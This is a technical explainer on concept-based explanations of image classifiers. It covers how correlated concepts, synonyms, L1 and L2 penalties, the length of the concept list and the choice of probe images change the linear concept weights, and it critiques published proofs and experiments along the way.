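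The formula for the change in weights is exact only for least squares without a penalty, and some models have no such formula. *Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models* (2026) notes that the weights for a reduced set of variables have an explicit formula in linear regression but not in the Cox model, a standard tool for survival times, so software has to find them numerically. Post-hoc bottlenecks that predict class labels use a classification loss and a penalty, so for them the formula is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size. In logistic regression on labels, dropping a useful concept also usually shrinks the other weights somewhat, even if that concept is statistically independent of the others.

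### When the weights stay the same

In least squares, a new concept leaves the existing weights alone if either factor in the product is zero.

The first factor, *δ*, is zero for every listed concept when the new concept is uncorrelated with all of them. If the network's logit were *a* − 0.5*b* + 0.7*c*, where *c* is the activation for an uncorrelated concept such as "blurry", grass and lawn would get weights of 1 and −0.5 whether or not "blurry" was on the list. Berk and colleagues note that a coefficient has the same value in every model only when the predictors are uncorrelated, as in some designed experiments.

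Adding or removing a concept can change another concept's weight even when the two are uncorrelated. Suppose the logit is *a* − 0.5*b* + 0.3*c*, where *a* is grass, *b* is lawn, and *c* is now fence, which has no correlation with grass and a correlation of 0.3 with lawn. Leaving fence off the list changes the weight of lawn from −0.5 to −0.25, because lawn's weight now includes part of fence's effect. The weight of grass also falls, from 1 to 0.8, to offset the change in lawn's weight.

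The second factor is zero when the new concept gets no weight because it adds nothing to the prediction once the others are known. In the original example, where grass and lawn completely determine the logit, "meadow flowers" could correlate strongly with the pasture score and still get a weight of zero, and grass and lawn would keep their weights. Many irrelevant concepts likewise leave the other weights unchanged, at least with unlimited data.

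Concepts in natural images are usually correlated. In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) note that birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails, and that patients with lung lesions tend to be on support devices. They report strong correlations in a dataset of birds and weak ones in a dataset of computer-drawn shapes. Adding or removing a concept is therefore likely to change some of the other concepts' weights for the kinds of images people want explained.

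### Variance inflation

So far the weights have had exact values, but in practice the analyst estimates them from a limited number of pictures. Correlation among the concepts makes these estimates less precise. Ding gives the variance of a least-squares weight as

variance of the weight = (*σ*² / *S*) × 1/(1 − *R*²)

Here *σ*² is the variance of the errors, and *S* is the sum of the squared deviations of the concept's activation from its mean, which grows with the number of pictures. *R*² is the share of the activation's variance that the other listed concepts predict. The last factor is the *variance inflation factor*. With two concepts, *R*² is their squared correlation *r*², so for grass and lawn the factor is 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.78. The typical error grows by the square root of this, about 1.67. A correlation of 0.95 would give a variance inflation factor of about 10, and a correlation of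 0.99 would give about 50.

With 100 probe pictures and errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in the weight of lawn would be 0.1 if lawn were the only concept. It would be 0.17 with grass also on the list, and 0.71 if the correlation between lawn and grass were 0.99. An error of 0.71 is larger than the weight itself, so chance could easily give the weight the wrong sign.

Errors in the two weights also tend to go in opposite directions when the concepts are positively correlated. If the estimate for grass is too high, the estimate for lawn is probably too low. At a correlation of 0.8, the typical error in the difference between the weights is three times the typical error in their sum. The pictures therefore give a fairly good estimate of the combined weight of grass and lawn, but a much less accurate estimate of how that weight is split between them.

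In a longer list, *R*² depends on all the other concepts together, so it can be high even when every pairwise correlation is low. Suppose "animal" is the sum of ten uncorrelated activations for individual species, all with the same variance. Its correlation with each species is only 0.32, but the ten species together predict it perfectly, so *R*² is 1 and the inflation factor is infinite.

The errors here are the part of the logit that no weighted sum of the listed concepts can match. They exist even though a trained network normally gives the same logit every time it receives the same picture. A different set of probe pictures would have different errors and so would give different weights. The exact example with grass and lawn has no such errors, so almost any set of pictures would give weights of 1 and −0.5. Adding a concept can shrink the errors, so it doesn't always make the weights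 less precise. *R*² can only stay the same or rise, but if the new concept explains much of what was left over, *σ*² falls, which may more than offset any rise in *R*². An irrelevant concept that correlates with the others inflates the variance of the weights without this reduction in *σ*².

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) compared joint fits with methods that score one concept at a time. They used simulated images, for which they could establish how much each concept mattered. Of 100 concepts, 85 had no importance, but many of these were correlated, at up to 0.6, with a concept that mattered. In the main comparison, each method received 30 random concepts and 500 images. When the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, two one-at-a-time methods gave irrelevant concepts 8 to 16 times as much importance. Joint regression showed no such rise, but even at zero correlation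 it gave irrelevant concepts three to seven times as much importance as the researchers' own method did.

This is roughly what the formulas predict, since a joint fit removes the credit that a concept gets from its companions but has more quantities to estimate from the same images. This disadvantage was small for the network's final logit, which matters most for explaining an answer. There, a joint measure called partial *R*² had an error of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly better than the 0.15 of the researchers' own method. For the layer before it, partial *R*² needed about 5,000 images to match that method, which levelled off at about 250. The test was fairly mild, however, since a single correlation of 0.6 inflates the variance by a factor of only 1.56.

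### Synonyms

Concept lists written by language models easily contain two phrases for the same thing. In the extreme case, two such phrases, say "grass" and "turf", have identical activations on every picture. If "grass" alone would have a weight of 1, any two weights that add up to 1 give the same predictions, including 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. The matrix *X*ᵀ*X* then has no inverse, so least squares has no unique solution.

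A penalty can break the tie. An L2 penalty is smallest for an even split, so the weight of grass halves. An L1 penalty rules out 3 and −2, whose absolute values add up to 5 instead of 1, but it is equal for the other two pairs. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove both results for any pair of identical predictors. *Multiple Equivalent Solutions for the Lasso* (2017) shows more generally that when the lasso (least squares with an L1 penalty) has several equally good solutions, a weight that is positive in one is never negative in another.

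When an L1 penalty leaves open which concept gets the weight, the result may depend on the order in which the concepts are listed. Breheny notes in *Stability and the elastic net* that coordinate descent, a common algorithm that adjusts one weight at a time, can return different lasso estimates for different orderings of the same predictors. Sorting the concepts alphabetically could therefore move the weight from "turf" to "grass".

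Adding any amount of L2 penalty, however small, makes the weights of exact duplicates equal. Real synonyms are usually only near-duplicates, because CLIP has a slightly different embedding for each phrase, and for these the amount matters. Zou and Hastie show that if two predictors have weights of the same sign, the gap between the weights is at most proportional to

√(2(1 − *ρ*)) / *λ*₂

where *ρ* is their correlation and *λ*₂ is the strength of the L2 penalty. When *λ*₂ is tiny, this limit is too loose to guarantee similar weights even for a correlation of 0.99. For CIFAR-100 with 170 concepts, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a total penalty strength of 2/17,000, or about 0.0001, and only 1% of that was L2. Their penalty will therefore treat near-synonyms much as a pure L1 penalty would.

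A pure L1 penalty tends to select one predictor from a highly correlated group, and the choice can be nearly arbitrary. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) proves that the solution is unique with probability one when the predictors' values come from a continuous distribution, so two near-synonyms will normally get uniquely determined weights. But these weights depend on small differences between the two concepts' activations, and a different sample of images could reverse them.

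Either penalty can mislead readers of the table. L1 may give "turf" a large weight and "grass" zero, which wrongly suggests that the network ignores grass. L2 might give ten synonyms for grass about 0.1 each, so an unrelated concept with a weight of 0.3 would rank above them all even though grass matters more. Equal weights are also misleading when correlated concepts have different effects. Breheny gives the example of two neighbouring genetic variants that people almost always inherit together, only one of which is harmful. Grass and lawn are a similar pair because the network in the example responds to them in opposite ways.

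### More concepts than embedding dimensions

Weights can become undetermined even when no two concepts on the list are alike. Each activation is an inner product with the embedding, so an embedding of *d* numbers can give at most *d* linearly independent activations. If the list has more than *d* concepts, at least one activation is an exact weighted sum of others, no matter how many images the analyst collects.

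The toy network has three-number embeddings, with the vectors (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) for grass and (1, −1, 0) for cow. Let fence have the vector (0, 1, 0) and barn (1.8, 0.1, 0.6), and let the activations be plain inner products. The barn vector is the sum of the other three, so the barn activation is always the sum of their activations. These two sets of weights then give the same pasture score for every possible picture:

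| | Grass | Cow | Fence | Barn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second set | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

Fence counts as evidence for pasture in the first set and against it in the second, and barn goes from irrelevant to as important as cow. The network's behaviour is equally consistent with both sets, so the penalty determines which one is chosen. A pure L1 penalty is 3.9 for the first set and 3.1 for the second, so it would select the second.

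Some concept lists are this long. The label-free model for ImageNet has 4,505 concepts, while the embeddings of ResNet-50, a standard image network, have 2,048 entries. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used shorter lists with CLIP, with at most 822 concepts for embeddings of 1,024 entries. When a list is shorter than the embedding, the least-squares weights are unique if there are enough pictures and no concept vector is a combination of others, but variance inflation can still be severe. The number of pictures sets a similar limit because, as Ding notes, least squares has no unique solution when there are more predictors than observations.

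### A longer list and a weaker penalty

In the original post-hoc method, adding concepts can change the existing weights even if every new concept is irrelevant and uncorrelated with the old ones, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues divide the penalty by the number of concepts. Going from 170 concepts to 527 on CIFAR-100 at the same *λ* therefore cuts the penalty on each weight by more than two thirds.

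The effect is easiest to see in a squared-error fit with standardised, uncorrelated activations. In this case, an L1 penalty moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount and sets weights smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2 for a short concept list, a concept with an unpenalised weight of 0.6 gets 0.4, and one with 0.15 gets zero. If the list doubles in length, the amount falls to 0.1 and the weights become 0.5 and 0.05. The second concept now appears in the explanation, although the new concepts are uncorrelated with it.

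This doesn't happen in every experiment with the method. The researchers report fixed penalty strengths for some datasets, including 0.001 for COCO-Stuff. They also tune the strength on held-out images, which could offset the division. Comparing two lists requires knowing the penalty on each weight, because equal values of *λ* can produce different penalties.

### A different question or a noisy answer

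The two analysts who list grass beside different concepts have no reason to expect the same weight for it, because each weight is estimated with different concepts held fixed. Berk and colleagues argue that a coefficient is defined only relative to the set of predictors in the model, and that a predictor outside the set has no coefficient, rather than a coefficient of zero. A list of 170 concepts that includes grass has about 7 × 10⁵⁰ subsets that also include it, and each may give grass a different weight.

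Even with a million pictures, the weight of lawn would still be +0.3 on its own and −0.5 beside grass, because the two models have different targets. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) separates an estimate, which is computed from a finite sample, from its target, which depends on expected values. It notes that the targets generally differ between a model and a smaller one that uses only some of its variables.

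A longer concept list is not clearly more correct than a shorter one, because nobody has a complete list of what a network responds to. The term "omitted-variable bias" implies that the longer list is right, which makes sense when an economist estimating the effect of a job-training programme has left out a known cause of both enrolment and earnings. Berk and colleagues give no special status to the largest model, and warn that extra variables can "adjust away" the effect of interest. If the list includes "green" and "thin blades", grass may get almost no weight even if the network responds strongly to it, because little about grass varies once those two stay fixed. With a short list, a concept can get weight for something the list leaves out, as when lawn gets a positive weight for the grass that comes with it.

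Estimation noise, by contrast, is a defect. It makes the weights vary with the sample of pictures or the random seed, even when the network and the concept list stay the same. Unlike the effect of changing the list, sampling noise shrinks as the probe dataset grows, and using four times as many pictures typically halves the error. Some of the noise enters before the linear fit. Raman and colleagues trained concept vectors repeatedly with different seeds and checked whether each concept kept the same nearest neighbours among the others. Agreement was low for the datasets of birds and computer-drawn shapes.

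When an analyst changes the concept list and retrains, both causes may be at work, so she needs to know how much the weights would have changed if she had retrained with the same list. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses such a baseline to compare two designs of bottleneck model. It measures the overlap between the two designs' most heavily weighted concepts, and the same overlap between two models of one design trained from different seeds. The two overlaps were similar, so changing the design altered the top concepts about as much as changing the seed did. The same baseline would work for two concept lists, if the comparison covers only the concepts they share.

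Near-synonyms such as grass and turf are hard to weight separately. The weight of grass with turf held fixed has to be estimated from pictures in which grass varies and turf does not, and hardly any such pictures exist, so the estimate is noisy. The analyst can look for more pictures that separate the two concepts, or merge the concepts and estimate a single weight.

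## What happens when the list is too long or leaves out what the model uses?

An *over-complete* concept list contains many concepts that are irrelevant to the task, and an *under-complete* list lacks concepts that the network uses. According to Piratla and colleagues, ordinary regression ranks irrelevant concepts at the top when the list is over-complete, and gives large weights to concepts that hardly matter when important ones are missing. Their experiments show both problems, but their proofs don't fully explain them. The cause matters to an analyst because shortening the list helps only if its length is causing the problem.

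### One relevant concept among many

The first proof concerns a network whose output is *y* = *w* · *x*, a weighted sum of the entries of the embedding *x*. An analyst estimates a vector for each of *K* concepts. Only the first concept is relevant, and its estimated vector is exactly *w*. The other estimates have an error of typical size *σ* in every entry. The true vectors of these concepts are at right angles to *w*, so their weights should be zero.

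Suppose *w* and all the true concept vectors have length one. By the paper's formula, least squares gives the relevant concept a weight of 1, and each irrelevant concept a weight that varies around 0 with a standard deviation of *σ*. The relevant concept ranks first only if all the other weights are below 1, which has probability

Φ(1/*σ*)^(*K* − 1)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed number falls less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. For *σ* = 0.5, Φ(2) is 0.977, so a single irrelevant concept rarely wins. With 10 irrelevant concepts, however, the relevant one stays on top with a probability of only 0.79, and with 50 the probability is 0.32. If the analyst ranks weights by size and ignores their signs, these figures fall to 0.63 and 0.10.

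The probabilities follow from the formula, but the formula doesn't describe a joint least-squares fit. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so the proof sets the inner product of any two different concept vectors to zero. This turns the joint fit into separate fits, one per concept, in which an irrelevant concept's weight depends on its inner product with *w*. But *w* is also the relevant concept's vector, so the proof sets this inner product to zero in one step and keeps it in the next.

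In a joint fit, the analyst looks for weights that make the weighted sum of the concept vectors equal to *w*. A weight of 1 for the relevant concept and 0 for the rest is a solution. It is the only one if no concept vector is a combination of the others and there are at least as many varied pictures as concepts. Suppose *w* and the relevant concept's vector are both (1, 0), and the analyst estimates an irrelevant concept's vector as (0.5, 1) when it is really (0, 1). Fitted alone, the irrelevant concept gets a weight of 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. Fitted together with the relevant concept, it gets exactly 0, and adding 50 similar concepts would not change the weights in a space with enough dimensions.

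The formula also leaves out how much the errors lengthen a concept vector. CLIP's smaller models have embeddings with 512 entries, and an error of 0.5 in each entry raises the squared length of a vector from 1 to about 129. The typical weight of an irrelevant concept is then 0.004 instead of 0.5, even in a separate fit. The proof needs many dimensions to get near-right angles, but having many dimensions also makes the failure it predicts less likely.

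### When irrelevant concepts do come first

Irrelevant concepts can still outrank relevant ones if the activations of the relevant concept are noisy. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, point out that noise in one concept shrinks its own weight and distorts the weights of the others. Suppose the pasture network's logit depends only on how much grass a picture contains. The cow activation has no effect on it, but has a correlation of 0.8 with the true amount of grass. If the analyst measures grass with an error, least squares gives these weights when all the true quantities are standardised:

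| Typical error in the grass activation | Weight of grass | Weight of cow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Cow gets a weight because its activation helps estimate how much grass there really is. A longer list can include more concepts that help in this way. With ten concepts like cow, related to each other only through grass, and an error of 1, the weight of grass falls to 0.05 and each of the ten gets 0.11, so grass ranks last even though it is the only concept the network uses. A concept that is uncorrelated with the rest keeps its weight, although Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar write that noise in one concept distorts all the other weights.

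Too few pictures can have the same result, unless the listed activations reproduce the logit exactly. Suppose the data are normally distributed, with 51 independent, standardised concepts, and the part of the logit they can't explain has a standard deviation of 1. With 200 pictures, the typical error in a weight is about 0.08. With 56, it is nearly 0.6, and the largest of 50 such errors is usually around 1.3, enough to exceed a real effect of 1.

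A third cause is a list with more concepts than the embedding has entries. Many sets of weights can then reproduce *w* exactly, and the penalty determines which one the fit returns. Suppose *w* is (1, 0) and the list contains the relevant concept, also (1, 0), along with (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Weights of 0.625 on the last two reproduce *w* without the relevant concept. Their absolute values add up to 1.25, so an L1 penalty is lower with a single weight of 1 on the relevant concept. Their squares add up to only 0.78, so an L2 penalty is lower when the weight is spread out. When all the concept vectors have length one, the L1 penalty is always lowest with all the weight on the concept that matches *w* exactly.

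### Adding animals to cars and fruit to colours

Piratla and colleagues tested long lists on networks whose training they controlled. They pasted the letter U or Z into the top left corner of photographs of cars and planes. In one training set every car had a U and every plane a Z, in another the letters were swapped, and in a third they were random. They trained a small network on each set. The concept list had seven parts of cars, such as headlights and wheels, three concepts for planes (wings, landing gear and sky), and the two letters.

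With these twelve concepts, every tested method passed a basic check. U was most important for the class "car" in the network trained with U on all cars, less important in the one trained with random letters, and least important in the one trained with U only on planes.

The researchers then added up to 50 names of animals and recorded the average rank of the original twelve concepts. A perfect ranking would keep this average at 6.5, and a random one would raise it to 31.5 with all 50 animals added. The average rose steadily for Y-CBM and O-CBM, the adapted post-hoc and label-free methods. The researchers' estimator, U-ACE, which reduces the weights of concepts with uncertain scores, still ranked the original concepts highly with 50 animals on the list.

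They present this as confirmation of their theory, but the photographs suggest that noisy concept scores are the cause. The dataset consists of cars and planes, so an accurate detector would give "giraffe" almost the same low score on every picture. A concept whose score never varies can't help a linear model predict anything, so with accurate scores, adding animal concepts would do no harm, however many there were. CLIP's scores for "giraffe" do vary, for reasons that have little to do with giraffes, and the linear model can use that variation when it is fitted.

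The choice of names also makes the test harder to interpret. The list includes "jaguar", which is also a make of car, and both "wildebeest" and "gnu", which are the same animal. It may also be wrong to expect all twelve original concepts to rank high, because a network that can tell cars from planes by a letter in the corner may not use headlights.

A second experiment used plain coloured images with some pixel noise. Red and green images formed one class, and blue and white images formed the other. When the list contained only the four colour names, the methods gave red and green positive importance for their class and blue and white zero or negative importance. Piratla and colleagues then added names from a list of 49 fruits and tracked the score of the fruit rated most important. The added names again affected U-ACE far less than the other methods.

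However, many of these fruit names suggest a colour, such as red for "tomato", "cherry" and "strawberry", green for "lime" and "cucumber", and blue for "blueberry". CLIP may well score "tomato" higher on a red image than on a blue one. If so, "tomato" is closer to a synonym for "red" than to an irrelevant concept, and the two share weight as synonyms do. An explanation that lists tomatoes would still mislead a reader, since the images contain none. The measure also tends to rise with the number of fruits, because the highest of 49 scores will usually exceed the highest of five.

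The proof assumes a regression without a penalty, but Piratla and colleagues used a penalty to fit both Y-CBM and O-CBM. They fitted Y-CBM with a lasso, reducing its penalty to 0.001 because the default made every weight zero, and O-CBM with a logistic regression at its default setting. When they explained the scene network using one image collection, they made O-CBM's penalty a hundred times weaker, and the average difference between its concept ranks and those from the fit to human labels rose from 0.12 to 0.29 of the list's length. Too weak a penalty may therefore cause some of the harm from a long list.

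### Weights of 19 and −18

For under-complete lists, Piratla and colleagues consider a network that responds to a single direction *u*, so its output is *u* · *x*. The list has only two concepts, and both point almost entirely along another direction *v*, at right angles to *u*. If their overlaps with *u* are 0.1 and 0.05, the concept vectors are

*c*₁ = 0.1*u* + 0.9*v*
*c*₂ = 0.05*u* + 0.95*v*

One would expect both concepts to get weights near zero. By the paper's formulas the weights are (1 − 0.05)/(0.1 − 0.05) = 19 for the first and −(1 − 0.1)/(0.1 − 0.05) = −18 for the second. (The paper prints the second formula without its minus sign.) They are correct:

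19*c*₁ − 18*c*₂ = (1.9 − 0.9)*u* + (17.1 − 17.1)*v* = *u*

The contributions along *v* cancel, and what remains is exactly the direction that the network uses.

Piratla and colleagues regard these weights as a mistake, and they have a good case. If the embeddings vary equally in all directions, the first concept alone explains 1.2% of the variance in the output and the second 0.3%, yet a reader who sees a weight of 19 will think the first concept matters enormously. The weights also depend on tiny details of the concept vectors. If the second overlap were 0.15 instead of 0.05, the weights would be −17 and 18, so both signs would flip after a change that no one could see in the names or example pictures.

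On another reading the explanation is right, because the two concepts together determine the output completely, although neither describes *u* well. The output does rise by 19 if the first activation rises by one while the second stays fixed. But the two activations have a correlation of 0.998, so with the second fixed, the first typically varies by only about 0.05, which changes the output by about 1. No realistic picture would raise the first activation by a full unit without also changing the second.

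The second reading requires nearly perfect activations. Suppose each activation includes an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, about a ninth of its normal variation. Least squares then gives weights of 2.4 and −2.2, and together the concepts explain 13% of the variance instead of 100%. The same happens if each concept has a small component of its own that is unrelated to the output. Large, opposite weights on two similar concepts are therefore usually a warning, and the share of variance that the pair explains on new pictures shows whether the combination is real. Even when it is real, the weights are evidence about the difference between the two concepts and only weak evidence about either one alone.

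### The "red or blue" list

To test this setting, the researchers returned to the coloured images and used a list of four phrases: "red or blue", "blue or red", "green or blue" and "blue or green". Each phrase names one colour from each class, so they expected all the weights to be about zero. U-ACE gave weights between 0 and 0.1. The other two methods gave these:

| Concept | Y-CBM | O-CBM |
|---|---|---|
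| Red or blue | −75.4 | −1.8 |
| Blue or red | 21.9 | −1.9 |
| Green or blue | −1.4 | 1.6 |
| Blue or green | −23.1 | 1.6 |

"Red or blue" and "blue or red" mean the same thing, yet Y-CBM gives them weights of opposite sign. As with the weights of 19 and −18, the fit uses a small difference between two nearly identical concepts, which here comes only from the effect of word order on CLIP's embedding. O-CBM gives the reversed phrases similar weights, but it too gives weight to phrases that should have none.

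The weight of −75.4 may have a smaller effect than its size suggests, because Y-CBM's activations are CLIP scores, which often vary little from picture to picture. If the score for "red or blue" varied by 0.02, a weight of −75.4 would change the predicted logit by about 1.5. O-CBM uses different activations and a different kind of regression, so its weights are on a different scale.

Their claim that none of the phrases can help to predict the class needs a qualification. Suppose a perfect detector scored each phrase as true or false. Only "red or blue" would be true for a red image, and only "green or blue" for a green one. Both would be true for a blue image and neither for a white one. An image is therefore in the class "red or green" exactly when one phrase is true and the other is false, so the two phrases together determine the class. A linear model can't use this rule. With equal numbers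 of each colour, neither phrase correlates with the class, and the correct linear weights are zero. A list can thus contain everything needed to predict the network's answer while every weight in the explanation is zero.

### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for how much of a network's behaviour a concept list can account for. They compute the concept scores for each input and train a small network, with 500 hidden units, to turn these scores back into an embedding. They then pass the result through the remaining layers of the original network, which stay frozen, and count how often the final answer is right. The *completeness* of the list is

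(accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

A score of 1 means the concepts are enough to match the network's accuracy, and 0 means they are no better than chance.

An example in the paper shows that completeness measures a whole list of concepts, not its individual members. Suppose a network combines several independent yes-or-no concepts by *exclusive or*, so that its answer depends on whether the number of true concepts is odd or even. Completeness is 1 when every concept is on the list, but drops to 0 if even one is missing, because the rest don't reveal whether the total is odd or even. With perfect detectors, the "red or blue" list also has a completeness of 1, although each phrase alone would score 0.

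In practice a short list can be enough. Yeh and colleagues applied their method to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.89 if guessing gives 0.5. But the method found these concepts by searching for directions that would maximise this score, and the researchers named them afterwards. They describe one concept by its most frequent words, which include "worst", "awful" and "waste", and another by "excellent", "perfectly" and "wonderful".

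*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that, for a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, the main part of the score is the accuracy of the best guess about the network's answer from the concept alone. Suppose 40% of the pictures contain grass, and the network classifies 90% of these as pasture but only 20% of the rest. The best guess is "pasture" when there is grass and "not pasture" otherwise, and its accuracy is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.84.

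Yeh and colleagues compare the recovered answers with the true labels, so a list can score well without accounting for the network's mistakes. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) instead measure the smallest error that any function of the concept scores can achieve in reproducing the network's own outputs. Under this measure, the concepts for the pasture network would also have to account for its mistaking golf courses for pastures.

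They also prove that the output error is at most the error in reconstructing the embedding from the concept scores, multiplied by the greatest sensitivity of the remaining layers. In a test on ResNet-50 with 5, 25 or 50 discovered concepts, the output error was about a quarter of this limit at the last layer, mainly because the reconstruction errors lay mostly in directions to which that layer responds weakly. A list can therefore miss much of what is in an embedding and still account for most of the output.

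The same result implies that a long list can be complete regardless of what its concepts mean. If the list has as many random directions as the embedding has entries, and none is a combination of the others, the embedding can be reconstructed exactly. As Kůr and colleagues say, the meaning of the concepts needs a separate evaluation. High completeness shows only that the activations carry enough information. Low completeness is more useful, since it shows that the network uses something the activations don't capture.

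The relevant test of a table of linear weights is how well a *linear* function of the activations reproduces the logits on new pictures. If a more flexible function does much better, as it would for the perfectly scored "red or blue" list, the concepts matter in combinations that a table of weights can't show.

### Noticing that a concept is missing

Researchers often study missing concepts by deleting some from a list they regard as complete. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two such tests, which cut the 112 bird attributes to 22 and 85 animal attributes to 9. The full bird list predicts the species perfectly, but this is easy because its labels come from a majority vote. Even a list that predicts the species perfectly may leave out something a network responds to, such as a background or pose that no annotator recorded.

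Giving a model an extra channel for unlisted information doesn't reliably make up for missing concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses computer-generated robots and leaves out a concept that affects the right answer, the shape of the feet. One type of model encoded foot shape in its extra channel, even for new types of robot, but its last layer couldn't use the information for those new types. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* reports that some models with extra channels didn't benefit from human corrections to their concepts when the list of bird attributes was incomplete. They did benefit when the list included all 112 attributes, though some only slightly. These models had their concepts built in during training, so the results bear only indirectly on explanations of existing networks.

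A common check can't reveal concepts missing from the list, because it only deletes concepts already on it. *CBM-Bench* (2026) removes a model's concepts one at a time, starting with the most useful, and treats a fast drop in accuracy as a sign of "output completeness". Most models lost accuracy after only a few deletions, but this only shows that their predictions depend on a small number of the listed concepts.

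Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for contradictions among the listed concepts instead. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance from the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to rise when the other falls. On a round Earth, going deeper underground shortens both, which the traveller can't explain without adding depth to the list of concepts.

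To find such cases, the researchers extract unlabelled directions from the embeddings with a *sparse autoencoder*, which describes each embedding as a combination of a few recurring patterns. They compare every pair of listed concepts with every unlabelled direction. Two concepts that both oppose the same direction should resemble each other. If they oppose each other instead, the three are "frustrated". The researchers measure similarity in a way that gives more weight to the parts of the embedding that affect the answer in borderline cases. In 50 simulations of each geometry, frustration was significantly higher on the round Earth than on the flat one. With an ordinary measure of similarity, there was no significant difference.

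In the flat simulation, depth still helps determine the right answer, but it is independent of the two distances, so the method isn't expected to flag it. This is tolerable for least-squares explanations, where leaving out an uncorrelated concept doesn't change the other weights. A more serious problem is that the method can also miss a correlated concept. If "lawn" and "meadow flowers" resemble each other and both resemble the missing "grass", there is no contradiction to detect, yet both can be assigned importance that belongs to grass.

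### How many concepts are enough?

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar ask which lists allow a linear classifier to predict well. They compare the expected error with a list of |*C*| concepts, *R*_C, with the error *R*₀ of a classifier trained directly on the embeddings. For *n* training examples and embeddings of *d* entries that vary equally in all directions, their theorem states that

*R*_C = (1 − *n*(*d* − |*C*|) / ((*d* + 2)(*d* − 1))) *R*₀ + *n*(1/*d* + (*d* − *n*) / ((*d* + 2)(*d* − 1))) *ε*

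Here *ε* is the squared length of the part of the ideal weight vector that no combination of the concept vectors can express. The first term favours short lists, while the second penalises lists that leave out part of the ideal vector. The second term's coefficient grows with the number of examples.

The direction of both effects is plausible, but the exact formula can't be right in general. With *d* = 512, *n* = 100 and a list of 50 concepts that leaves nothing out (so *ε* is zero), the formula gives an error of 82% of *R*₀. But the theorem assumes labels without noise, and 100 such examples are enough to determine 50 weights exactly, so the true error is zero. The proof replaces the pseudo-inverse of a product of two matrices with the product of their pseudo-inverses, which is valid only in special cases.

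A standard result for least squares gives a sounder version of the trade-off. If the embeddings are normally distributed and there are enough examples, the expected error is

*ε*(*n* − 1) / (*n* − |*C*| − 1)

Whatever the list leaves out acts as noise, and a longer list has more weights for that noise to disturb. Compare a list of 50 concepts that leaves out 0.1 with a list of 200 that leaves out only 0.02:

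| Training examples | Error with 50 concepts | Error with 200 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 220 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 400 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar found the same pattern when they classified CIFAR-10 pictures from CLIP's concept scores. They used between 40 and 10,000 training examples and repeated each run with ten random seeds. Lists of fewer than 100 concepts did better with few examples, and lists of more than 200 did better with many.

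They conclude that a concept which doesn't reduce *ε* should usually be left out, especially when examples are scarce. That is sensible advice for building a classifier, but such concepts can help explain a model. An analyst who suspects that the pasture network responds to fences has to put "fence" on the list to find out, and a weight reliably close to zero would be a useful answer.

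## How much do the explanations depend on the images used to compute them?

The explanations depend heavily on the images. When Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene network with two collections of photographs, the two lists of top concepts for any given scene shared at most one entry. This is partly because a new collection usually comes with a different concept set.

### Images and concepts come together

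An annotated dataset supplies the probe images and also determines which concepts have labels. Two datasets may label the same things differently. ADE20K and Pascal are both part of Broden, but ADE20K uses "autobus" and "shelf" where Pascal uses "bus" and "shelves".

A dataset also fixes how often concepts occur together, and this changes the weights. Take the network whose pasture logit is 1 × grass − 0.5 × lawn. In the earlier example, the two activations had a correlation of 0.8. Suppose a second collection has more open country and fewer gardens, so that the correlation is only 0.2:

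| Concepts listed | Weights at correlation 0.8 | Weights at correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grass and lawn | 1.0 and −0.5 | 1.0 and −0.5 |
| Grass only | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Lawn only | +0.3 | −0.3 |

When the concept set includes both grass and lawn, the choice of images doesn't affect the weights, because the two concepts account for the logit exactly. If lawn is the only concept, computing its weight on new images reverses the sign. A weight can therefore depend on the images because the concept set is incomplete. It can also depend on them because the network isn't linear in the concepts, so the best linear fit varies with the images used.

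The images also affect concept vectors, even though each vector is trained separately. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) shows that in a collection of celebrity portraits, the vectors for "beard" and "mustache", which often appear together, point in similar directions, while those for "mustache" and "makeup" point in opposite ones. TCAV scores therefore depend on which concepts appear together in the images, even though they don't depend on the rest of the concept list.

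### One network, two collections

The network that Ramaswamy and colleagues explained was a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. They used 19,733 images from ADE20K and 10,103 from Pascal. For each collection, they fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty that predicts the network's answers from the human concept labels. These are the concepts with the largest weights for five of the ten scenes they picked at random:

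| Scene | ADE20K | Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
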